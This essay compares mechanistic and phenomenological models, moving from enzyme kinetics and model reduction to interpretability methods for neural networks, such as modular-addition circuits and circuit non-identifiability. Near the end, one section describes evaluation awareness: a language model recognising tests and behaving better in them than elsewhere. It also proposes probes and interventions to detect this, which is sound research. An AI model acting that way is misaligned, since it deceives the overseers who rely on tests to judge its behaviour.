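The Michaelis–Menten equation is badly wrong for the slowest pair and almost exact for the fastest. *The Michaelis–Menten Reaction at Low Substrate Concentrations* points out that the 1913 assumption effectively requires a small *kc*. But the model does not stop being mechanistic at any particular speed. The steady rates of the pairs (100, 50) and (1,000, 500) differ by only 0.6 per cent, so a chemist who measures the product to within one per cent could tell them apart only by measuring during the first hundredth of a time unit.

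People can also reach the formula by starting from data. According to *Logic modeling and the ridiculome under the rug*, Michaelis and Menten first fitted a phenomenological equation to the measured speeds of a reaction, then proposed the complex to explain it, and confirmation came three decades later. But the idea of the complex was older. *The mechanism distinguishability problem in biochemical kinetics* (Schnell, Chappell and colleagues, 2006) traces it to Victor Henri, whom Michaelis and Menten acknowledged.

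Fitting the equation to data gives two numbers, a maximum rate of 0.25 and a half-way concentration of 0.5. Someone who knows how that same equation is derived also knows that the maximum rate is *kc*·*E*₀, so doubling the enzyme will double the maximum rate and leave the half-way concentration unchanged.

### Removing what the data cannot constrain

Michaelis and Menten needed some chemical insight to see that binding might reach equilibrium almost at once. Transtrum and Qiu use a procedure called the manifold boundary approximation method, which finds such simplifications more or less automatically. The modeller first chooses which predictions the simpler model has to preserve, and how accurately. The procedure then has four steps:

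1. Estimate the parameters and calculate how strongly small changes in them affect the chosen predictions. These sensitivities make up the Fisher information matrix, and its eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the combination of parameters that data would constrain least.
2. Change the parameters along that combination, correcting the direction along the way, until some of them head towards zero or infinity.
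3. Work out that limit in the equations by hand, as in the derivation above. The new model has one parameter fewer.
4. Adjust the remaining parameters to bring the new model's predictions as close as possible to the old one's, and start again.

The name comes from a geometric picture. Suppose the chosen predictions are the amounts of product at times 5, 10 and 15. Each setting of *kf*, *kr* and *kc* gives three numbers, the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible settings form a solid body called the model manifold. For the enzyme reaction, this body is long in one direction, thin in another and much thinner in the third. Every point inside is therefore close to the surface, so a model restricted to the surface can approximate the full one. One face corresponds to the Michaelis–Menten equation. On another face, *kr* is zero, so binding is irreversible, an approximation that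 Donald Van Slyke and Glenn Cullen made in 1914.

Taking a parameter to infinity means only that the chosen predictions no longer depend on its exact value. Its value in the cell need not be infinite, or even very large. There can also be more than one face to choose from. In *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, Transtrum (2016) works through a two-parameter example with two quite different limits and concludes that reduced models are not unique. In his experience, though, the order of the steps has little effect on the final model of a long reduction.

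Transtrum includes artificial neural networks among the models that suit the method, but a reduced network could represent only what the original did. The enzyme formula describes molecules because the equations it came from did, and Transtrum and Qiu say that the method must start from a more or less complete microscopic model. They estimate that it can handle several hundred parameters, far fewer than a modern network has.

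### From 48 parameters to one

Transtrum and Qiu's main example, the 48-parameter model of cell signalling, shows how much the result depends on what the modeller wants to predict. Kevin Brown and colleagues built the model in 2004 to describe how a cell responds to two hormones, EGF and NGF. Each sets off a chain of reactions that ends with the protein ERK. EGF activates ERK temporarily, a pattern called adaptation. NGF keeps ERK active, and this difference helps determine what type of cell develops.

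Transtrum and Qiu needed 18 parameters to preserve the behaviour of every protein in the model. For the proteins that Brown's team had actually measured, 12 were enough. Six could reproduce ERK's response to both hormones, and four its response to EGF alone. If they asked only for the general shape of that last response, two were enough:

d[ERK]/d*t* = *θ*₁[EGF] − *P*·[ERK]

d*P*/d*t* = *θ*₂[ERK]

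Here *P* is a rescaled measure of another protein, P90/Rsk. ERK raises *P*, and *P* lowers ERK, forming a negative feedback loop. In Brown's model, *θ*₁ is about 1.558 and *θ*₂ is about 0.977. Choosing a suitable time unit removes one more parameter and leaves the ratio *τ*, which is about 1.6.

An experimenter could measure *τ* from a response curve without knowing that ERK exists, so in that sense *τ* is phenomenological. But because *τ* is linked to reaction rates and concentrations, Transtrum and Qiu can also work out how it would change if a mutation altered one of the proteins. They concede that a precise line between the two kinds of model is hard to draw. They classify a model by what the modeller claims about reality. Brown's model is mechanistic because he and his colleagues claim that its proteins exist and affect one another as the equations state. By that criterion, the two-equation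 loop is mechanistic too, despite its rough fit.

Their criterion works better for single terms than for whole models. A modeller can say fairly definitely whether *P* stands for a protein, or *Kd* for how readily a substrate dissociates from an enzyme. But a model that combines such terms with others that only improve the fit doesn't fit naturally into either category.

Calmodulin, a protein that binds calcium, is a similar case. Biochemists usually fit its binding curves with formulas that leave out its changes of shape. *Modulation of Calmodulin Lobes by Different Targets* (Lai, Brun and colleagues, 2015) instead models each half of the protein as switching between a shape that binds calcium weakly and one that binds it strongly. A biochemist can use the constants in a model like this to calculate the constants in one of the older formulas.

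### Rival mechanisms with the same behaviour

Working back from the curve to the mechanism is much harder. Lai and colleagues first tried to fit their model to the binding curve of one half of calmodulin. The two most important parameters were *L*, the ratio of weak-binding to strong-binding molecules when no calcium is attached, and *c*, which is smaller when the two shapes differ more in how tightly they hold calcium. An *L* of about 100 with a *c* of about 0.01 fitted very well, but so did an *L* above 1,000 with a *c* below 0.001, and so did the values in between. With the first pair of values, the protein often changes shape on its own and calcium has a modest effect; with the second, it rarely changes shape until calcium holds it there. Lai and colleagues could rule out the first pair only by adding measurements made in the presence of other molecules that calmodulin binds.

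Henri had met a more serious version of the problem in 1902, because his two candidates differed in their parts as well as their numbers. In his alternative scheme, the complex does not form product. It ties up enzyme for a while, and the product comes from a separate, direct reaction between enzyme and substrate. The rate law has the same form as the Michaelis–Menten equation, so a reaction can obey that equation without following the Michaelis–Menten mechanism, according to the IUPAC Gold Book, the chemists' dictionary of standard terms.

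Schnell and colleagues prove that even perfect measurements of the substrate cannot distinguish the two schemes if the other quantities are free to vary. For example, by their equations, a Michaelis–Menten mechanism with *kf* = 100, *kr* = 50, *kc* = 1 and *E*₀ = 0.25 uses up the substrate in the same way at every moment as a dead-end-complex scheme with a binding constant of 100, an unbinding constant of 51, a direct-reaction constant of 2 and 0.245 units of enzyme.

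The two mechanisms differ in how fast they make product, but only at the start of the reaction. With [S] = 1, the Michaelis–Menten mechanism makes no product at first, because the complex has to form, and its rate then rises to 0.166. The dead-end mechanism's rate starts at 0.49 and falls to 0.166 as the complex forms and leaves less free enzyme. In the vast majority of enzyme reactions the complex lies on the path to the product, but Schnell and colleagues cite evidence of a dead end in one reaction of an enzyme from horseradish.

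Transtrum and Qiu found the same ambiguity in the adaptation they had reduced to *τ*. A cell can adapt through negative feedback, in which the response switches itself off, or the stimulus can turn on both the response and, more slowly, something that suppresses it. After a single step in the stimulus, the two designs can produce statistically indistinguishable curves. They conclude that "phenomenology alone cannot identify mechanisms". The ambiguity depends on the experiment, though. They note that adaptive systems can respond differently to other kinds of stimulus, just as the two enzyme schemes differ in the first moments of product formation. Matching behaviour narrows the candidates to mechanisms that give the same results for everything measured so far, and a new kind of measurement can distinguish between them.

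### What counts as a part

The Michaelis–Menten equation summarizes a single enzyme's behavior without showing the mechanism behind it, but in a model of a cell the equation often serves as one part of the mechanism. Transtrum and Qiu build small adaptation networks largely from Michaelis–Menten terms, one for each influence of one protein on another, and describe such a network as a middle ground between phenomenology and mechanism. *Mathematical analysis of the regulation of competing methyltransferases* likewise uses a simple formula for an enzyme whose real sequence of steps is long and well studied. The formula is enough until the data suggest that the finer steps matter.

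The 3M requirement, that a model's variables correspond to a mechanism's components, does not settle which components to use. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that for any phenomenon an enormous range of models will meet the mechanists' core conditions, since each represents organised parts that change according to rules. It concludes that mechanists need further constraints to pick out the handful that are good explanations. The word "level" can also mislead here. *Notes to Mechanisms in Science* (Craver, Tabery and Illari, 2024) distinguishes levels of mechanism from scales of size and from scientific disciplines. A lower level contains the working parts of a particular mechanism, so whether an enzyme is a part or a whole depends on the mechanism.

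The best summary can also change with conditions. Muhammed, Manias and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven identification of biological systems using multi-scale analysis*, note that the enzyme reaction has three standard simplifications, each accurate for different concentrations and rates. They tested software that searches time-series data for a short differential equation, and found that it could fail when the data covered conditions suited to different simplifications. They then used neural networks to estimate how the system responds to small disturbances, divided the data accordingly, and ran the search on each portion, which recovered the right simplification for each. Each learned equation described the reaction correctly, but only under the conditions that produced its data.

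### One spectrum or several?

Biologists have tried to replace the two-way division with a graded one. *The Spectrum of Mechanism-Oriented Models and Methods for Explanations of Biological Phenomena* (Hunt, Erdemir and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes seven types of model. The first three are descriptions, and the other four are simulations built on them.

| Type | What it contains | An example |
|---|---|---|
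| I. Mechanistic explanation | A provisional causal story, sometimes with equations | Hodgkin and Huxley's nerve impulse |
| II. Analogous-mechanism model | A mechanism borrowed from engineering or chemistry | A muscle as a contracting element with springs |
| III. Model mechanism | Parts and activities that map onto biological ones | Early tumours in the milk ducts |
| IV. Simulation of a mechanistic explanation | Equations for the causal story, solved by computer | Brain rhythms that inhibitory cells help to time |
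| V. Simulation of an analogous-mechanism model | Equations for the borrowed mechanism | Blood sugar and insulin as a simple feedback system |
| VI. Simulation of a model mechanism | Software parts that imitate biological ones, with equations for some processes | The immune response to tuberculosis in the lung |
| VII. Computational model mechanism | Software parts that all work as a mechanism while the program runs | Liver damage from acetaminophen |

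The liver example shows that the most lifelike models can test an explanation in a way that a verbal account cannot. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) damages the liver first around certain small veins. The accepted explanation was that more of the drug's toxic by-product forms there. When researchers built that explanation into virtual mouse livers, the simulation matched measurements of how the body processes the drug but did not produce the pattern of damage. Two versions that were more complicated also failed, and a fourth succeeded. The accepted explanation could fail this test because the parts of the virtual liver had to produce the damage themselves.

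More oddly, Hunt and colleagues put Hodgkin and Huxley's model in the lowest category, together with a three-step verbal account of how drugs kill liver cells, although the model predicted the speed and shape of the nerve impulse. They did so because Hodgkin and Huxley declined to claim that their mechanism was the real one. The ranking therefore measures how closely a model imitates known biology, and a model can rank low and still predict very well.

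Hunt and colleagues draw six separate scales: the type of explanation, how well biologists know the phenomenon, how much they know about what generates it, how much of the explanation survives translation into mathematics, how safely a modeller can extend the mathematics without changing its meaning, and how closely the running program resembles the organism. They say that positions on the first three often go together. Parts of a single model can also fall at different positions. In one brain simulation they discuss, the individual neurons belong to type IV, but the network is closer to type V because nobody had data on the actual connections and the modellers wired the cells at random.

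The amount of detail in a model, what its terms stand for, and the evidence that they stand for it can vary separately, so "spectrum" is misleading if it suggests a single line. The Michaelis–Menten derivation removes detail, but *kc* and *Kd* still refer to what molecules do, and the evidence for the complex is as strong as before. Conversely, a modeller can add dozens of named parts that nobody has observed.

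## Can behaviour alone tell us how a network works?

Behaviour can rule out some accounts of how a network works, but even testing every possible input cannot identify the right one. Telling the remaining accounts apart takes a new kind of measurement, as it did with the two enzyme schemes. Network researchers have better access to what they study than chemists do, because they can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them and repeat the run as often as they like. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this access has not led to understanding. Researchers know the arithmetic that every part of a network performs, but they usually still can't explain how the whole network plays Go or predicts a protein's structure.

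### What behavioural methods can establish

A test suite, which is a collection of inputs with known correct answers, shows how often a network is right on those kinds of inputs, but not why. Other behavioural methods try to explain individual outputs. A feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, by how much it affected the output. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network closely enough for people to study the surrogate instead.

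LIME, a widely used tool from 2016, combines the two. Suppose a network has classed a film review as negative. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs the network on each copy, and fits an equation of the form

score ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

where *z*₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is missing, and so on. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. If "tedious" gets a large weight, deleting that word changed the network's verdict a good deal.

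Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, credit LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better. They also see a use for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the result. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough. But they argue that neither method shows how a network gets from input to output, or predicts what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. LIME can't show how a network works because it uses only inputs and outputs. Two networks that always gave the same outputs would get the same explanation, apart from chance differences in the altered copies of the input, even if they worked differently inside.

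One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method would highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

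Ordinary reliability testing would have caught this failure if a tester had happened to try labelled fruit, so Kästner and Crook's claim that it could not have foreseen the failure is a little too strong. But there are far too many possible images to try, so a tester has to guess where the failures are. Someone who knows about the units that respond to both words and pictures has a good idea where to look.

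### How to take a network apart

Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study trained networks as biologists study organisms. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (short for "explainable AI"), develops this proposal in the terms that Craver and other mechanist philosophers use. Researchers decompose the network into parts and locate an operation in one of them. They intervene on the parts to find out what each one causes, then recompose what they have learned into a model of the whole.

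Decomposing a network starts with choosing its parts. Single units are often a poor choice because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that track some property of the input, and circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections that together perform a task.

To locate an operation, researchers often use a probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can read the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from the third layer, that information is present there, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can read a person's age from an X-ray of their hand, though the bones don't use that information.

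Interventions test whether a network uses the information in its internal states. In an ablation, researchers delete an activation or replace it with an uninformative value and see what gets worse. An interchange intervention is more precise: it replaces an internal state in the network's run on one input with the corresponding state from its run on another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that a certain group of units holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 2, 3 that group should hold 3, and on 4, 5, 6 it should hold 9. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the group's activations with those from the other run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12, although the correct answers to the two problems are 6 and 15. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the hypothesis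 predicts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Harding's three criteria from 2023 for saying that activations represent a property. The activations have to carry information about the property, as a probe can show. The network has to use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Finally, the network has to be able to misrepresent the property, so that inserting activations from another input can make it treat the present input as something it isn't.

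Recomposition is the hardest step, and researchers often skip it. Rabiza's example of doing it properly is from 2021, when Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied a curve-detecting circuit that had formed in an image-recognition network during training. They worked out the circuit's algorithm and then wrote it into a new network from scratch.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have studied addition modulo a prime more thoroughly in this way than any other task. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime *p*. A clock does the same with 12 in place of *p*, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The task is unusually well suited to asking what behaviour alone can tell us, because it has so few possible inputs that anyone can test a network on all of them.

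Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used *p* = 113, which allows 12,769 pairs of numbers, and trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of them. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models, and uses a step called attention to combine information from different positions in its input. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. It became nearly perfect on the unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

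They concluded that the network adds by rotation. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It then combines the two points using the school identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally it gives every possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

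One circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer eight too high scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer eight too high only about 1.4, because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

Much of the support for this account came from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its errors much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten directions in the activations that correspond to the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, and the loss halved. When they deleted just those ten, the network did worse than random guessing.

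Nanda and colleagues could also watch the mechanism form. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's performance on both training and test pairs hardly changed, so someone who saw only its behaviour would have concluded that nothing was happening. But over this period, removing the five frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, which showed that the network was coming to rely on rotation for answers it had previously memorised. The sudden improvement on test pairs came later, as the network lost what was left of the memorised solution.

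### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with *p* = 59 and found that some seemed to add in a different way. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between their points, which lies inside the circle.

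An ordinary clock face shows why this works. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 on the clock, such as 8 and 6, 5 and 9, or 12 and 2, has its midpoint on the line joining 1 and 7. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 4 and 10 add up to 2, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. With a prime *p*, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. Networks dealt with this by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it was right 33 per cent of the time. With three circles, it was right 91 per cent of the time.

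The two algorithms give the answer *c* these scores:

| Algorithm | Score for answer *c* on one circle |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)\| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) |

The Clock and Pizza formulas both give the right answer the highest score, so even a complete test of the networks' answers could not tell them apart. But the Pizza score has an extra factor that depends on the difference between the two inputs and shrinks towards zero as they approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two networks and found that the right answer's score depended little on the difference in the network with learned attention, but strongly in the one with fixed attention. Once they had isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores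 and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

Strictly speaking, those scores are behaviour too. A tester who knew both formulas and recorded the network's confidence in each answer could have told the formulas apart without looking inside the network. But nobody had thought of the Pizza formula until Zhong and colleagues examined how the network arranged its numbers.

Later work has changed this account considerably. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks all carry out one general strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.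 A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by in this way. Instead, each frequency in the network favours a cluster of candidate answers, and several frequencies together single out one. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this in networks with learned embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each input).

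Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed a flat disc, as the midpoints in a Pizza should, rather than the circle expected from a true Clock. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

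This undermines part of Nanda and colleagues' explanation, because they thought that attention multiplied the sines and cosines together. Their evidence that the network depends on a few frequencies holds up better, since every later account keeps those frequencies. The difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured also remains. The two networks may well share a strategy but carry it out differently, in which case whether they have "the same mechanism" depends on how detailed the comparison is.

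Multiplication modulo a prime looked much less orderly. Earlier researchers found that networks seemed to use all the frequencies at once, and suspected an algorithm that people would struggle to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the disorder to the analysis, which had used the waves suited to addition. Multiplication has its own waves, because every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the researchers analysed the network in these terms, its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency, and it turned out to add the exponents. They could read this mechanism only because they had the right domain theory, in this case number theory, which the network's designers had not built in.

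### When several mechanisms pass the same tests

Researchers accepted the rotation explanation partly because nobody had a serious rival that passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check every possibility. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the usual tests.

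Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". There are two ways to investigate which of these a network uses, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

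The researchers first searched a network with six hidden units for circuits that could do the task without the rest of the network. They found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that fitted the activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect results, they found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

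As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

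Many of the explanations in these counts differ only slightly, but slight variations can't account for two different algorithms both scoring perfectly. A network with far more capacity than its trivial task needs may also be a poor guide to a language model with little spare capacity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of how this can happen. A network copies its input *X* to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If *B* is deleted, the network still works, so *A* alone looks like the circuit. If *A* is deleted instead, *B* alone looks like the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because each has one unit. In this case the ambiguity came from using too few kinds of test, and changing one unit while leaving the other running resolves it. If *X* is 1 and a researcher sets *A* to 0, the output stays at 1, but a circuit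 with only *A* in it predicts 0. Of the possible circuits, only the one that contains both units predicts the results of all such changes.

Other replies question whether we should want a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations at different levels of abstraction are bound to differ, since a complete listing of a circuit is also, trivially, an explanation of it. This is true of the Clock and the remainder theorem, since one can be a detailed version of the other, but it doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who held the level of detail fixed and still found explanations that contradict one another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes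 more modestly that researchers who find a circuit that produces a behaviour should not claim to have found the circuit that causes it.

Evidence from real language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search software returned circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. The second result is more worrying, because two careful teams could study the same behaviour and report mechanisms that really differ. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neurons that a typical analysis would report, in three families of language models. Alternative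 circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Two standard ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

How much a circuit reveals also depends on the size of its components. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components stay much the same from one input to the next, but they are also nearly the same for unrelated tasks, so these circuits reveal little about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change from input to input. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes requiring more evidence before accepting a circuit, using a checklist that includes comparison with a baseline, tests on new data, and a check on whether a search from a different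 random seed finds the same circuit.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is something definite to find in a network. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and are falsifiable.

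They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The film-review equation that LIME fits could at best be behaviourally faithful, because it has no intermediate steps to compare.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. A network performs one particular computation on each input, but many simplified descriptions of that computation can match the activations about equally well, so it is difficult to decide which is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on what people want it for. Someone who needs a guarantee that a system is safe will require a more precise match than someone who wants to steer its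 behaviour roughly.

The requirement that explanations be about the network alone also has a drawback. People usually deal with a system that may run the network many times, give it tools or combine it with other networks, and a complete account of the network might not explain what that system does.

In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (2026), Rabiza argues that studying a network's parts will not always explain it, because the parts of a large network may interact so much that none has a distinct function. He proposes adding explanations based on the overall shape of a network or its data. In his simplest example, from Christopher Olah, points on a line belong to class A if they lie between −1/3 and 1/3, and to class B if they lie between −1 and −2/3 or between 2/3 and 1. If each layer has only one unit, and the unit's output always rises or always falls as its input increases,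 class A stays between the two halves of class B however many layers there are, so no single threshold can separate the classes. With two units in a layer, one can switch on at −1/2 and the other at 1/2, and the points in class A are those for which only the first is on.

The explanation is convincing without tracing the network's weights, because no possible weights would have worked. Like the example of the fluid with no special direction, it shows that an explanation need not describe a mechanism. But it explains why a network must fail. It is usually harder to explain why a particular network succeeds, because many arrangements of weights would work and the shape of the data doesn't determine which one the network has.

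### Explaining a network by its training

Finding a mechanism in a trained network also doesn't explain why training produced that mechanism rather than another. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues say they want a theory that explains this, which they call learning mechanics. It would use the network's architecture, data, task and weight-update rule, all of which researchers know exactly, to predict broad features of the result of training. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

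Simon and colleagues claim only that parts of such a theory exist so far. One part is already useful to engineers. Theorists worked out how to adjust a network's settings as its layers get wider, so that a learning rate chosen on a small network still suits a large one. Other parts are at an earlier stage. Researchers know that a network's loss falls as a power of its size and of the amount of data, but nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in advance. Simon and colleagues list these scaling laws beside Kepler's laws, as regularities found by measurement. By that comparison, much of what people know about training is still phenomenological.

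He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simple network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. During training the frequencies compete, and the one that begins strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left. Each neuron's answer is noisy, but the phases of neurons that share a frequency end up spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel. If the same competition took place in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, its five frequencies depended a good deal on its random starting weights.

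This is a different kind of explanation from the rotation algorithm, and it supports different predictions. Knowing the algorithm is enough to predict what will happen if a frequency disappears from the finished network, whereas someone who knows the dynamics can predict from the initial weights which frequency each neuron will adopt.

The result is not inevitable, however. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training a network with one neuron does not always leave the neuron with a single frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that showing a network can add with waves doesn't explain why training would find them, and that some theories assume waves from the start. It tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

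Everything in these studies is tiny compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues expect that building up to one will take a long time, and they concede that this kind of theory is too low-level to explain by itself what a network's features mean.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A network that gets all 12,769 sums right will keep getting them right, so how it adds is mostly of scientific interest. When a system meets new situations, tests show only a sample of its behaviour. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport scanner with CLIP's weakness, which might pass every test with ordinary luggage and then miss a weapon because of a written label. They argue that testing is necessary but must be combined with knowledge of how the system works. They also note that under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to understand the systems' capacities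 and limitations.

Language models are harder to test than airport scanners in one respect, because a model may be able to tell from the wording or the artificial setting that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and developers have reported signs of it in recent models. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are a biased sample of its behaviour as well as a limited one. A model that behaves well everywhere would get the same results as one that behaves well only in what looks like a test, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't be sure from the model's behaviour alone that the tests are realistic enough.

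Internal methods can provide evidence here that a test suite can't. Researchers could train a probe to read from the activations whether the model is treating a situation as a test. They could then use an interchange intervention to replace that state during a test with the corresponding state from an ordinary conversation, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it did, they would have good evidence that its behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might carry the same information along a second route, like the network with units *A* and *B*. Researchers who altered only one route could wrongly conclude that the information made no difference.

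## How can a network's architecture carry domain theory?

A designer can build a theory into a network before training by choosing its parts, the connections between them, and any computations that stay fixed during training. Dobnik and Kelleher reach this conclusion in four steps.

People usually credit deep learning's success to large datasets, fast computers and the ability of networks to learn almost any function. Dobnik and Kelleher add that successful networks tend to have architectures suited to their tasks. A designer could use a fully connected network and leave training to find the structure, but in 2018 few did. Dobnik and Kelleher cite a 1989 report in which Yann LeCun argued that a network designed around its task generalises better to new data.

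These layouts reflect knowledge of the subject. In the translation systems of the time, one network read the entire source sentence before a second wrote the translation word by word. Designers chose this layout because languages order words differently, so the first word of a translation may depend on the last word of the original.

The third step draws on formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning and builds the meaning of a phrase by applying functions to one another. "The colour of the bird", for example, applies a colour function to whatever "the bird" picks out. A trained network is also a function, and an engineer can feed the output of one network into another. Backpropagation can then train the whole chain together, because the error signal passes back through every network in it.

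Dobnik and Kelleher conclude that a theory can specify which functions a network should contain and in what order, while the network learns its weights from data. They compare this to a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. A researcher can draw the arrows from theory and then estimate the strength of each influence from data.

The first step of the argument has held up least well, since transformers now do many of the jobs for which engineers once designed separate architectures. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that step, because an architecture could carry domain theory even if those of most successful networks didn't.

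Dobnik and Kelleher hope to combine the strengths of hand-written rules and learning from data, as they show in a table adapted from a slide by Stephen Pulman:

| | Wide coverage | Narrow coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep analysis** | The goal | Rule-based systems |
| **Shallow analysis** | Systems learned from data | Useless |

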